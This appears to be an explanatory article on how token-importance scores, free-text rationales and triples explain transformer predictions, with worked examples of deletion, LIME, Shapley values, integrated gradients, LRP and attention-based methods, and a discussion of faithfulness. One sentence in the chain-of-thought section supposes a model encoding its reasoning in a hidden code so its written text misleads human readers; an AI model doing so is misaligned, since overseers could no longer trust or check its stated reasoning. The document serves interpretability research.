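# Token-importance, natural-language and triple explanations of transformer models, and how faithful they are

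## Explanations of a transformer's prediction, and what it means for one to be faithful

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and outputs more text or a label. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output by looking at those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI therefore create explanations of individual predictions that people can read. An explanation may be a set of scores for the words of the input, a few sentences, or a list of short facts. Any of these can look right and still be wrong about what drove the prediction. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's prediction.

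### From tokens to probabilities

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A preliminary step cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 for the English–German system). The model looks up a learned vector for each token, 512 numbers long in the base version, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they started from, so a token's vector is a running sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats the whole prediction as a sum of these contributions.

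For the attention step, the model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the step is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw score for that pair. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the number of dimensions in a key, keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers are the *attention weights*, and each token receives an average of the value vectors weighted by them. A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. For an input of 30 tokens, one head produces 900 weights, and an encoder with six layers of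 eight heads (the original size) produces 43,200. A large weight does not necessarily mean that a token mattered, because it gives only a value vector's share of one average in one head, and later layers may use that average heavily or not at all.

At the top of the stack the model turns a vector into probabilities. For a model that predicts the next token, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

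$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where h_L is the last layer's vector at the current position, LN rescales it, and W_U is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary.

The ways to explain a transformer's prediction depend partly on whether the model is a fine-tuned classifier or a generative language model. To make a *fine-tuned classifier*, developers take a model such as BERT or DeBERTa, which has learned to fill in masked words, and train it further on labelled examples of one task. The classifier outputs only a probability for each label, so explaining it requires an added procedure. A *generative language model* such as Llama 2 outputs a token, appends it to the input and repeats. It can therefore produce a *self-explanation*, a text in which the model explains its own answer, for example by writing a label and then reasons for it. Label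 probabilities are also available from generative models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, prompted Llama 2 models with a task description and 20 worked examples, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the labels.

### One prediction, explained three ways

Much of the research uses a task called *natural language inference* (NLI). The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to output whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Setzu, Monreale and Minervini, in *TRIPLEX*, a conference paper of 2021, illustrate the task with a news sentence: "Mice given a substance found in red wine lived longer despite a fatty diet", followed by the words "a study shows". They pair this premise with three hypotheses:

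- "Mice fed with red wine lived longer despite a fatty diet" (entailment)
- "Mice fed with red wine did not live as long despite a fatty diet" (contradiction)
- the first hypothesis again, with orange juice in place of red wine (neutral).

Here is the entailment prediction explained in each of the three forms. No model produced these entries; they only show the formats.

| Form | Explanation of the label "entailment" |
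|---|---|
| Scored tokens | wine 0.24, mice 0.21, longer 0.19, red 0.17, lived 0.10, study 0.01 |
| Sentence | The mice got something that is in red wine and they lived longer, so mice fed with red wine lived longer. |
| Triples | (mice, given, substance), (substance, found in, red wine), (mice, lived longer despite, fatty diet) |

The first form is a *token-importance explanation*. Setzu and colleagues object that scored tokens mean something only in their place in the text: "wine 0.24" leaves open what the wine has to do with anything. The second is a *free-text rationale*, which reads easily and can bring in background knowledge that the input lacks. A *triple* is a fact in the form subject, predicate, object. It keeps the relation between the words, and a reader can understand it without the premise at hand, which is what Setzu and colleagues want from their algorithm, TRIPLEx. (For NLI,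 TRIPLEx takes its triples from the premise and then swaps words for more general ones.)

Suppose the model has learned the crude rule of outputting "entailment" when more than three quarters of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The first hypothesis shares nine of its eleven words with the premise, the contradicting one seven of fourteen, and the orange-juice one seven of eleven, so the rule correctly picks out the first of the three. The sentence in the table would then be false as an account of the model, and the triples would suggest that the model used facts that played no part in its prediction, but nothing in the table would reveal this. A strict reader might also dispute the label, since mice that get a substance found in wine have not necessarily had any wine.

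### Post-hoc and by design

A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the prediction. TRIPLEx and most token-scoring methods are post-hoc. In an explanation *by design*, the predicting model itself produces the explanation. Commonly, one part of the network selects some of the input words (an *extractive rationale*) and a second part makes the prediction from those words alone. Because the second part never receives the other words, there is much better reason to trust this explanation than a post-hoc method can usually offer.

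It is still not a guarantee. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) describes how the selection can itself carry the label. If the first part learns to pass on a dash for texts of one class and drop it for the others, the second part only has to check for a dash. The dash then does determine the second part's output, but a reader who sees it highlighted learns nothing about why the first part selected it.

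Free-text rationales are tied even less closely to the prediction. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) found that explain-first pipelines did not work as well on tasks that need reasoning, and turned to models that produce the label and rationale jointly. A joint model's label need not depend on its rationale, so they tested whether the two are at least associated, and found encouraging results for models built on T5, a generative transformer. Association is a necessary but fairly weak condition for faithfulness.

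Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a method claimed to be "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until others cast doubt on its faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that ordinary training never creates the structure that post-hoc methods try to recover, so developers should build it in from the start. They work for Guide Labs and are describing the company's own model, and the guarantee they offer covers particular kinds of question about an output, not the whole computation. The two positions are compatible, since a model's design can give a reason to expect faithful explanations, but those explanations still need testing.

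### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces people or resembles one they would give. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much it can differ from faithfulness with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users believe the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A more realistic example is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. This training rewards explanations that sound human, but it doesn't guarantee that they reflect how the model reached its answers.

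An explanation can be faithful even if its reasoning is poor. Siegel and colleagues gave the largest Llama 2 model a premise about three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis that the horses are scrawny. The model assigned 75.0% probability to neutral and 23.6% to contradiction. When they inserted the word "joyous" in the premise to describe the horses, the probability of contradiction rose to 94.4%. The model explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This is poor reasoning, since a thin horse can be happy. But the inserted word was the only change to the input, so it did move the prediction. Because the explanation mentions that word, it is faithful on the one factor the experiment tested.

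Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. They also reject comparison with correct answers supplied by people, since a model's mistakes need faithful explanations too. Their concern still applies to large language models, whose self-explanations Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Plausible to Actionable* as highly plausible and "questionably faithful".

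### What a test of faithfulness has to assume

If people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, a test has to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, and that requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use and found three such assumptions.

The *model assumption* is that two models reason in the same way exactly when they make the same predictions. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. Critics of attention have used this argument by training a second model that mimics the first model's outputs but yields different explanations. The assumption also implies that an explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, should reproduce the original model's decisions. The assumption is strong, since two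 programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, and the word-counting rule above agrees with a careful reader on whether each of the three mice hypotheses is entailed.

The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. If deleting "a study shows" from the mice premise doesn't change the label, the explanation should stay roughly the same too. One pair of inputs that fails this test is enough to show that an explanation method is unfaithful, but showing that a method is faithful would require searching a huge number of inputs.

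The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Token scores are meaningful only if something like this holds. The same is true of deletion tests, in which researchers remove the top-scoring tokens and expect the prediction to change, or keep only those tokens and expect it to stay the same. Independence is hard to believe for language. In "did not live as long", for example, the effect of "not" depends on the words after it. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves decline to endorse the assumption, and Herrewijnen and colleagues dispute all three assumptions for large language models.

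Under assumptions like these, a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method, and by 2020 the literature was full of such refutations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, because an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. They propose asking *how* faithful a method is, for a given model and task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. They left the formal definition to others, and Madsen and colleagues offer one candidate. Suppose an explanation predicts that an edit to the input will change the model's output score by $\hat{\Delta}$, and the real change is $\Delta$. The explanation is faithful within a tolerance $\xi$ if $|\Delta-\hat{\Delta}|\le\xi$ for every edit in a stated family. The model's training must also have included edits of this kind, because its response to an *off-distribution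 input*, one unlike its training data, may reveal little about its normal behaviour. This definition makes the degree of faithfulness explicit, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance and the family of edits.

### Two questions about generated text

A generative model can write its reasons before its answer, as a *chain of thought*. This text then becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its answer, so it can be faithful in two senses. Siegel and colleagues use *explanatory faithfulness* for whether the text reports the factors that influenced the answer, and *causal faithfulness* for whether the answer depends on the text.

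To test the explanatory question, researchers change the input and look at the text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy rather than generosity. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) has a graded version of this test, which estimates how much each concept in a question affects the answer and how much the explanations imply that it does, then measures how closely the two estimates agree. To test the causal question, researchers keep the input fixed and edit the text, for instance by deleting a step or inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changes. *What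 Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between the computation that produces a decision given some text and the computation that produces an explanation given a fixed answer.

A text can do well on one question and badly on the other. The model wrote its remark about the joyous horses after its answer, so the answer cannot have depended on the remark, yet the remark contains the word that mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite failure. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, which is 30 cm, but the prompt includes a false line saying the sides add up to 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the line. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of dependence, because the written steps are not the real reason for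 the answer. But if an experimenter changed the 32 in that last step, the answer might well change too, and a test that only edits the text would then pass this chain of thought, even though it leaves out where the number came from. They therefore also require *completeness*, which means that the text has to disclose all the critical causes, though not every internal computation.

Siegel and colleagues give two further reasons for measuring the two separately. A capable model may not need written reasoning for an easy task, so its answer will not depend on any. A model could also come to use words differently from people, through gradual drift in meaning or a hidden code. Its answer would then depend on the text, but the text would still mislead a human reader.

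The terminology is not yet standard. *Walk the Talk?* calls its measure "causal concept faithfulness" although it addresses the explanatory question, and Madsen and colleagues use "causal faithfulness" for the accuracy of scores on tokens and concepts. Only the explanatory question applies to post-hoc token scores and TRIPLEx's triples, because the model makes its prediction before the explanation is produced.

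## How token-importance scores are computed

A token-importance method starts from one number in the model's output. This may be the probability of a label or its *logit*, the raw score that the final softmax turns into that probability. The method then scores each input token by its effect on this number or its share of it. Some methods only run the model on altered inputs, so they work for any classifier. Others need the model's gradients or the vectors inside its layers.

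### Removing words

In *leave-one-out deletion*, a researcher removes one token, runs the model again and takes the fall in the output as the token's score:

$$s_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where f is the output and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token i. An input of n tokens needs n + 1 runs. The mice premise and its first hypothesis have 28 words between them, so deletion would take 29 runs if every word were one token.

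Now take an invented sentiment model that outputs positive numbers for favourable texts, and give it the text "not bad" and its parts.

| Words the model receives | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| bad | −0.6 |
| not bad | 0.4 |

Deleting "not" lowers the model's output from 0.4 to −0.6, so "not" gets a score of 1.0. Deleting only "bad" lowers it from 0.4 to −0.2, so "bad" gets 0.6. The scores add up to 1.6, which is four times the model's original output. Deleting either word removes the combined effect of the two, so each word's score includes all of that effect.

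Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove many random combinations of words instead of one word at a time. Their method, LIME, records the model's output for each altered text and fits a linear model g to the results. The linear model receives only a 1 or a 0 for each word, meaning present or absent, and its coefficients become the scores. LIME chooses the g that minimises

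$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

while using no more than K words. Here z' is the list of ones and zeros for an altered text z, and D is the distance of z from the original text x. The width σ sets how fast an altered text loses weight as it gets further from the original.

LIME works best when a model relies on single words. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier gets 94% of held-out posts right, but you couldn't tell from its accuracy alone that it relies on words unrelated to religion. For one post, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the "Atheism" class.

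With 5,000 altered copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining an image network took around ten minutes. The running time does not depend directly on the length of the text, but longer texts have more combinations to sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the scores, since two runs draw different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues had called LIME fairly robust to such noise, because copies far from the original get little weight.

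The choice of σ can matter more than the sampling. "Not bad" has only four versions, so suppose each enters the regression once. Let the full phrase have weight 1, the single words 1/2 each and the empty text 1/4. The best linear fit then gives "not" 0.6 and "bad" 0.2. With the same sentiment model, the scores approach the deletion scores of 1.0 and 0.6 as σ shrinks, and become 0.4 and 0 when all four versions have equal weight.

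None of these fits is exact, because no linear function of two words can match all four outputs. With the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the linear model predicts about 0.27 for "not bad", but the real output is 0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear for a faithful linear explanation, even close to the input. They suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user, which seems like the minimum a user should get.

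### Shapley values, and why "bad" can score zero

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among the members of a team. For text, the calculation adds the words one at a time to an empty input and measures how much each word changes the model's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders of adding the words.

"Not bad" has two orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the output by −0.2, and "bad" then adds 0.6. If "bad" comes first, it changes the output by −0.6, and "not" then adds 1.0. So "not" gets (−0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.4, and "bad" gets (0.6 − 0.6)/2 = 0. In general, for n tokens,

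$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all tokens and v(S) is the output when the model has only the tokens in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S arrive before token i.

Deletion therefore gives "bad" a score of 0.6, while its Shapley value is 0, and both are correct. The deletion score is how much the output falls when the word is removed from the finished phrase, which is what someone editing the text would want to know. The Shapley value is the word's share of the 0.4, averaged over adding it before and after "not". "Bad" lowers the output by 0.6 on its own and raises it by 0.6 after "not", so the two effects cancel out. Either number can mislead a reader who doesn't know its definition. The 0 suggests that "bad" is irrelevant, though the output would drop to −0.2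 without it, and the 0.6 suggests that "bad" is a favourable word.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, argues that every method depends on mathematical choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is right. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, meaning that two methods often put the same words in quite different orders. Some scores are still worse than others, because a researcher can choose a definition that doesn't fit the purpose or estimate the right quantity badly.

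Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer Shapley values. They consider explanations that are a base value plus one score per feature, a form that covers LIME and several other methods, and state three properties that such scores should have:

- The base value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- A feature missing from the input gets a score of zero.
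- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP. The theorem gives a unique answer only for a given choice of v(S), and it is hard to choose v(S) for a language model.

SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. To estimate it, Lundberg and Lee suggest treating the features as independent, but words in a text depend on each other. Sarpong and Commey point out that filling in absent features independently gives the same values as filling them in to suit the remaining ones only if the features are independent. In the example, the output of −0.6 came from the text "bad" alone. A researcher could instead average the model's output over the words that people write before "bad", some of which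 would be "not". If that average were −0.4, the Shapley values would change to 0.3 for "not" and 0.1 for "bad".

Exact Shapley values are also expensive, because they need the output for every subset of the tokens. For the 28 words of the mice example that is 2²⁸, or about 268 million runs. *Kernel SHAP*, Lundberg and Lee's faster method, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces the distance weights with

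$$\pi(z')=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

where |z'| is the number of words present. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the fit to pass through both. With these weights the regression gives exactly the Shapley values, and a sample of subsets gives an estimate of them.

Transformers pose a further difficulty for scores that assume each token adds a fixed amount to the output. Under that assumption, a second "bad" should change the output as much as the first. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer without position vectors cannot work this way. Its attention step averages value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so "bad" and "bad bad bad" must produce the same output. The paper also reports a similar mismatch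 in experiments on practical models, which do have position vectors. The theorem is about all possible texts, so a linear fit may still be close for deletions from one particular text.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a *value* for its effect on its own and an *importance* for its weight in combination with others. The output is the average of the values, weighted by a softmax over the importances. This can account for repetition but not for the phrase "not bad", because no weighted average of −0.2 and −0.6 equals 0.4.

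### Gradients and the choice of a baseline

Gradients can be used to score every token with one forward pass and one backward pass, instead of a separate run of the model for each token. The gradient of f with respect to an input number is the rate at which f would change if that number changed slightly. *Gradient times input* multiplies each number in a token's vector by its gradient and adds up the products. Some researchers instead use the length of the gradient vector or the mean of its entries. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) cites an evaluation in which none of these choices was consistently better than the others.

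Multiplying each input by its gradient can give scores that add up to more than the output. Let F = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1, so that F = 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 1, so x₁ gets a score of 1 × 1 = 1, and by symmetry so does x₂. The scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, which is the same double counting as in the deletion scores for "not bad".

*Integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight line. The line starts at a *baseline* x', an input that stands for the absence of information, and ends at the real input x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes the score for dimension i as

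$$\mathrm{IntGrad}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where α is the fraction of the line covered. For F with the baseline (0, 0), both inputs equal α at that point, so the gradient for x₁ is α. Its average between 0 and 1 is 1/2, and the input has moved by 1, which gives x₁ a score of 0.5. The same calculation gives x₂ 0.5.

These scores add up to 1, the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline. This property is called *completeness*:

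$$\sum_i A_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

with $A_i$ the score of dimension i. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the reason for wanting it, which is that completeness gives the size and sign of a score a meaning. A score of 0.5 is now half of the change in output. Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the change, however, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would be just as complete.

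The division depends on the baseline. If a researcher starts from (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), F is still 0 at the baseline, so the change to explain is still 1. But x₂ no longer changes along the line, so it gets a score of 0 and x₁ gets 1. Both sets of scores are complete and describe the same function at the same input, but they explain changes from different baselines.

Text has no obvious baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests replacing each token's vector with the zero vector. It also suggests choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole prediction. If the sentiment model output 0.3 for the zero vectors, the scores for "not bad" would add up to only 0.1. The zero vector and the points between it and the vector for "bad" don't correspond to any word, so the average can include the model's responses to inputs unlike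 those it was trained on.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. With four points for F, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average gradient is 0.625 and the scores add to 1.25. Completeness is a useful check because a total this far from 1 shows that four points are too few.

### Tracing the output through the layers

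*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts at the logit and works backwards, one layer at a time. At each unit it divides the *relevance* that has arrived from above among the unit's inputs. For a unit j that computes a weighted sum $z_j$ of its inputs $x_i$, with weights $W_{ji}$, the usual rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j W_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{z_j+\varepsilon}$$

where R is relevance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Say a unit receives 6 from one input and −4 from another, so that its sum is 2, and its relevance is 1. The first input then gets 3 and the second −2. The total stays at 1, a property called *conservation*, but the two parts are much larger than the whole because they oppose each other.

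This rule does not suit every step of a transformer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how early versions left out the feed-forward blocks. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for the whole model in *AttnLRP*. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. They derive this split, the 0.5 and 0.5 of the product example, from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

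Even when all its inputs are zero, the softmax outputs 1/N for each of N tokens, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. AttnLRP assigns that part to a hidden constant, which absorbs some of the relevance. In the normalisation layers, such a constant would absorb nearly all the relevance, so AttnLRP passes the relevance through those layers unchanged. Because constants absorb relevance in the softmax and in other layers, the token scores need not add up to the logit.

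AttnLRP needs relatively little compute. With a memory-saving technique, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. Achtibat and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their tests on large language models because it would have needed too much compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and computes it as gradient times input, with modified gradients. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes relevance through the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, and processes each operation only after all its relevance has arrived. This should reduce the work of writing rules for each new architecture.

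According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, LRP lacks *implementation invariance*, so its scores can differ between two networks that give identical outputs on every input. This is a defect under Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, which treats two models that always agree as reasoning in the same way. If the goal is to explain how one particular network reached its output, such differences are to be expected.

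The backward pass also gives scores for units inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small language model, Phi-1.5, the words "The ice bear lives in the", which it continued with "Arctic". They found a unit with high relevance in layer 17 that is active on texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the units affect the output, but it is weak evidence of how much the unit for cold mattered in the original run, because the researchers made both changes at once and the amplification was strong.

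DecompX, the method of Modarressi and colleagues, goes forwards instead. It stores each token's vector as a sum of n pieces, one for each input token:

$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

Here $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part of position i's vector in layer ℓ that DecompX attributes to input token k. In the first layer, these parts come directly from the input tokens. Each later layer processes them separately, and the classification head turns them into positive or negative contributions to each label's logit. For a 30-token input, DecompX carries 900 vectors through each layer instead of 30.

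Attention can be applied to each piece separately as long as the attention weights stay fixed, because a weighted average of sums is a sum of weighted averages. Activation functions aren't linear, so DecompX replaces each one with a straight line through zero that gives the right output for this input, and applies that line to every piece. It also divides the model's constants among the tokens, giving more to those whose pieces are large and point in the same or opposite direction as the constant. The contributions therefore add up to the logit.

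Token scores can add up correctly and still fail to predict what would happen if a token were removed. Suppose an activation function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it receives 3 from one token and −4 from another. The sum is −1, so the output is 0. The straight line used in place of the function has a slope of zero, so both tokens get a score of zero, even though the output would have been 3 without the second token. Fixing the attention weights has a similar effect, because a word that mainly changes where other words attend, as "not" may well do, gets no credit for that change.

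### Scores built from attention

Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions, but the model already computes these weights when it runs, and many methods start from them. The simplest method averages the last layer's weights over the heads. *Attention rollout* multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. If one position gives 0.4 of its attention to a second position, which gave 0.5 of its attention to a third in the layer below, the path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Rollout scores are never negative, and they are the same whichever label the user wants explained.

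Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, make rollout specific to a label. For each of the B layers they compute

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathrm{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\bigr)^{+}$$

and multiply the resulting matrices together. Here $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the label's output with respect to the attention weights in layer b, $R^{(b)}$ is their relevance, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The mean runs over the heads, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and I stands for the part of each vector that skips the attention step. Song and colleagues also pass relevance only through heads that follow certain grammatical relations or usually attend to one relative position, such as the previous token. This removes noise, but it decides in advance which heads can matter, and a head that implements a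 crude shortcut might not be among them.

Modarressi and colleagues object that rollout reduces the effect of one token on another to a single number per layer, while the actual effect is a vector with a direction. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, bring the direction back for a single attention layer. Their score for the effect of token j on position i is

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

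where α is the attention weight, $\tilde v_j$ is the token's value vector after the layer's output matrix, and $o_i$ is the layer's output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. The scores for a position add up to one.

For example, if one token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a one-dimensional value of −0.1, and a second has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2.4, the output is −0.08 + 0.48 = 0.4. The first token's contribution weight is then −0.2 and the second's is 1.2, although the first received four times the attention. Cunningham and Cirone found the same pattern in real models, where *attention sinks*, tokens (often the first in a text) that receive a lot of attention but carry little content, contribute against the direction of the other tokens. Their score also did better than attention weights in token-removal tests on four language models,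 although the main tests did not remove the sinks. Like attention weights, though, the score describes only what happens inside attention layers, not the final prediction.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a second network, ExpNet, to turn attention into scores. The explained model is BERT with a classification head, which makes its prediction from a special token at the start of the text. For each word token, ExpNet receives the attention from the special token to the word and from the word to the special token in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, which gives 24 numbers. ExpNet passes these through a hidden layer of 16 units and outputs a probability that the token is important. Its training targets are words that people marked as justifying the label, and it trains only on texts that BERT classified correctly.

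Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time, tested it on a third, and scored it with F1. This score combines the share of ExpNet's chosen tokens that people had also marked with the share of human-marked tokens that ExpNet chose.

| Test task | ExpNet | Best of 12 other methods | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |
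| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |

On grammatical acceptability, all twelve existing methods did worse than random choice, so beating them on that task means little. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet highlighted the training texts for the sentiment and grammar tasks, while people highlighted the test texts.

The larger problem is that ExpNet is both trained and tested on agreement with human highlights, which measures plausibility. If BERT relied on the word "Posting", this training would make ExpNet less likely to highlight it, because no person would mark that word as a reason. Mihaila argues that plausibility is the sounder basis for evaluation when the stakes are high, since deletion tests have their own flaws. But Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge misled by a convincing explanation is also a high-stakes case. Mihaila also notes that token scores may fail to capture the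 meaning of a phrase like "not bad".

### When the model writes more than a label

A classifier produces one obvious number to explain. A generative model that writes 200 tokens makes 200 predictions, so a researcher has to choose whether to explain one of them or the whole text. To explain the whole text, researchers usually use its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Both this choice and the scoring method affect how much computation is needed.

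| Method | Computation for one output number and n input tokens | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | n + 1 forward passes | nothing in particular |
| LIME | one forward pass per altered text, often thousands | the fitted model's output minus its constant |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward passes | output minus output without tokens |
| Gradient times input | one forward and one backward pass | nothing in particular |
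| Integrated gradients | a forward and a backward pass per point on the line | output minus baseline output |
| AttnLRP | two forward passes and one backward pass | the logit, less what constants absorb |
| DecompX | one pass with n vectors per position | the logit |

Gradient times input needs 200 backward passes to explain each token of a 200-token response separately, but only one to explain the log-probability of the whole response. With deletion, one forward pass over the prompt and the finished response gives the probability of every response token. A 100-token prompt therefore takes 101 forward passes in either case, one with the full prompt and one for each deleted token.

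Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token against the whole response:

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{-\mu})}$$

where r is the response, p the prompt and $p_{-\mu}$ the prompt with the token at position μ unknown. If the response has a probability of 2% given the full prompt and 0.1% with the token unknown, the ratio is 20 and the score is about 3.

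"Unknown" does not mean deleted. The prompt keeps its length, and the denominator averages over every token t that could stand in the gap:

$$P(r\mid p_{-\mu})=\sum_{t}P(r\mid p\text{ with }t\text{ at }\mu)\;P(t\mid p_{-\mu})$$

In "The film was not bad", the method would replace "not" with words like "very" and "so", weighting each by its probability under the model. This represents the absence of "not" better than deleting the word does. The last factor depends on words after the gap, but a language model predicts only forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate it from forward predictions. Evaluating the sum term by term takes far more computation than deletion. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens and a prompt of 20 tokens, the sum has 740,000 terms, whereas deletion needs 21 runs of the model.

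They tested the score on eight models but only seven prompts, and they caution that it describes the distribution of texts, not the model's decision process. The score also depends on the exact wording of the response. If changing a prompt word makes the model write "a decent film" instead of "quite a good film", the probability of the original wording falls and the prompt word gets a high score, even though the meaning has hardly changed.

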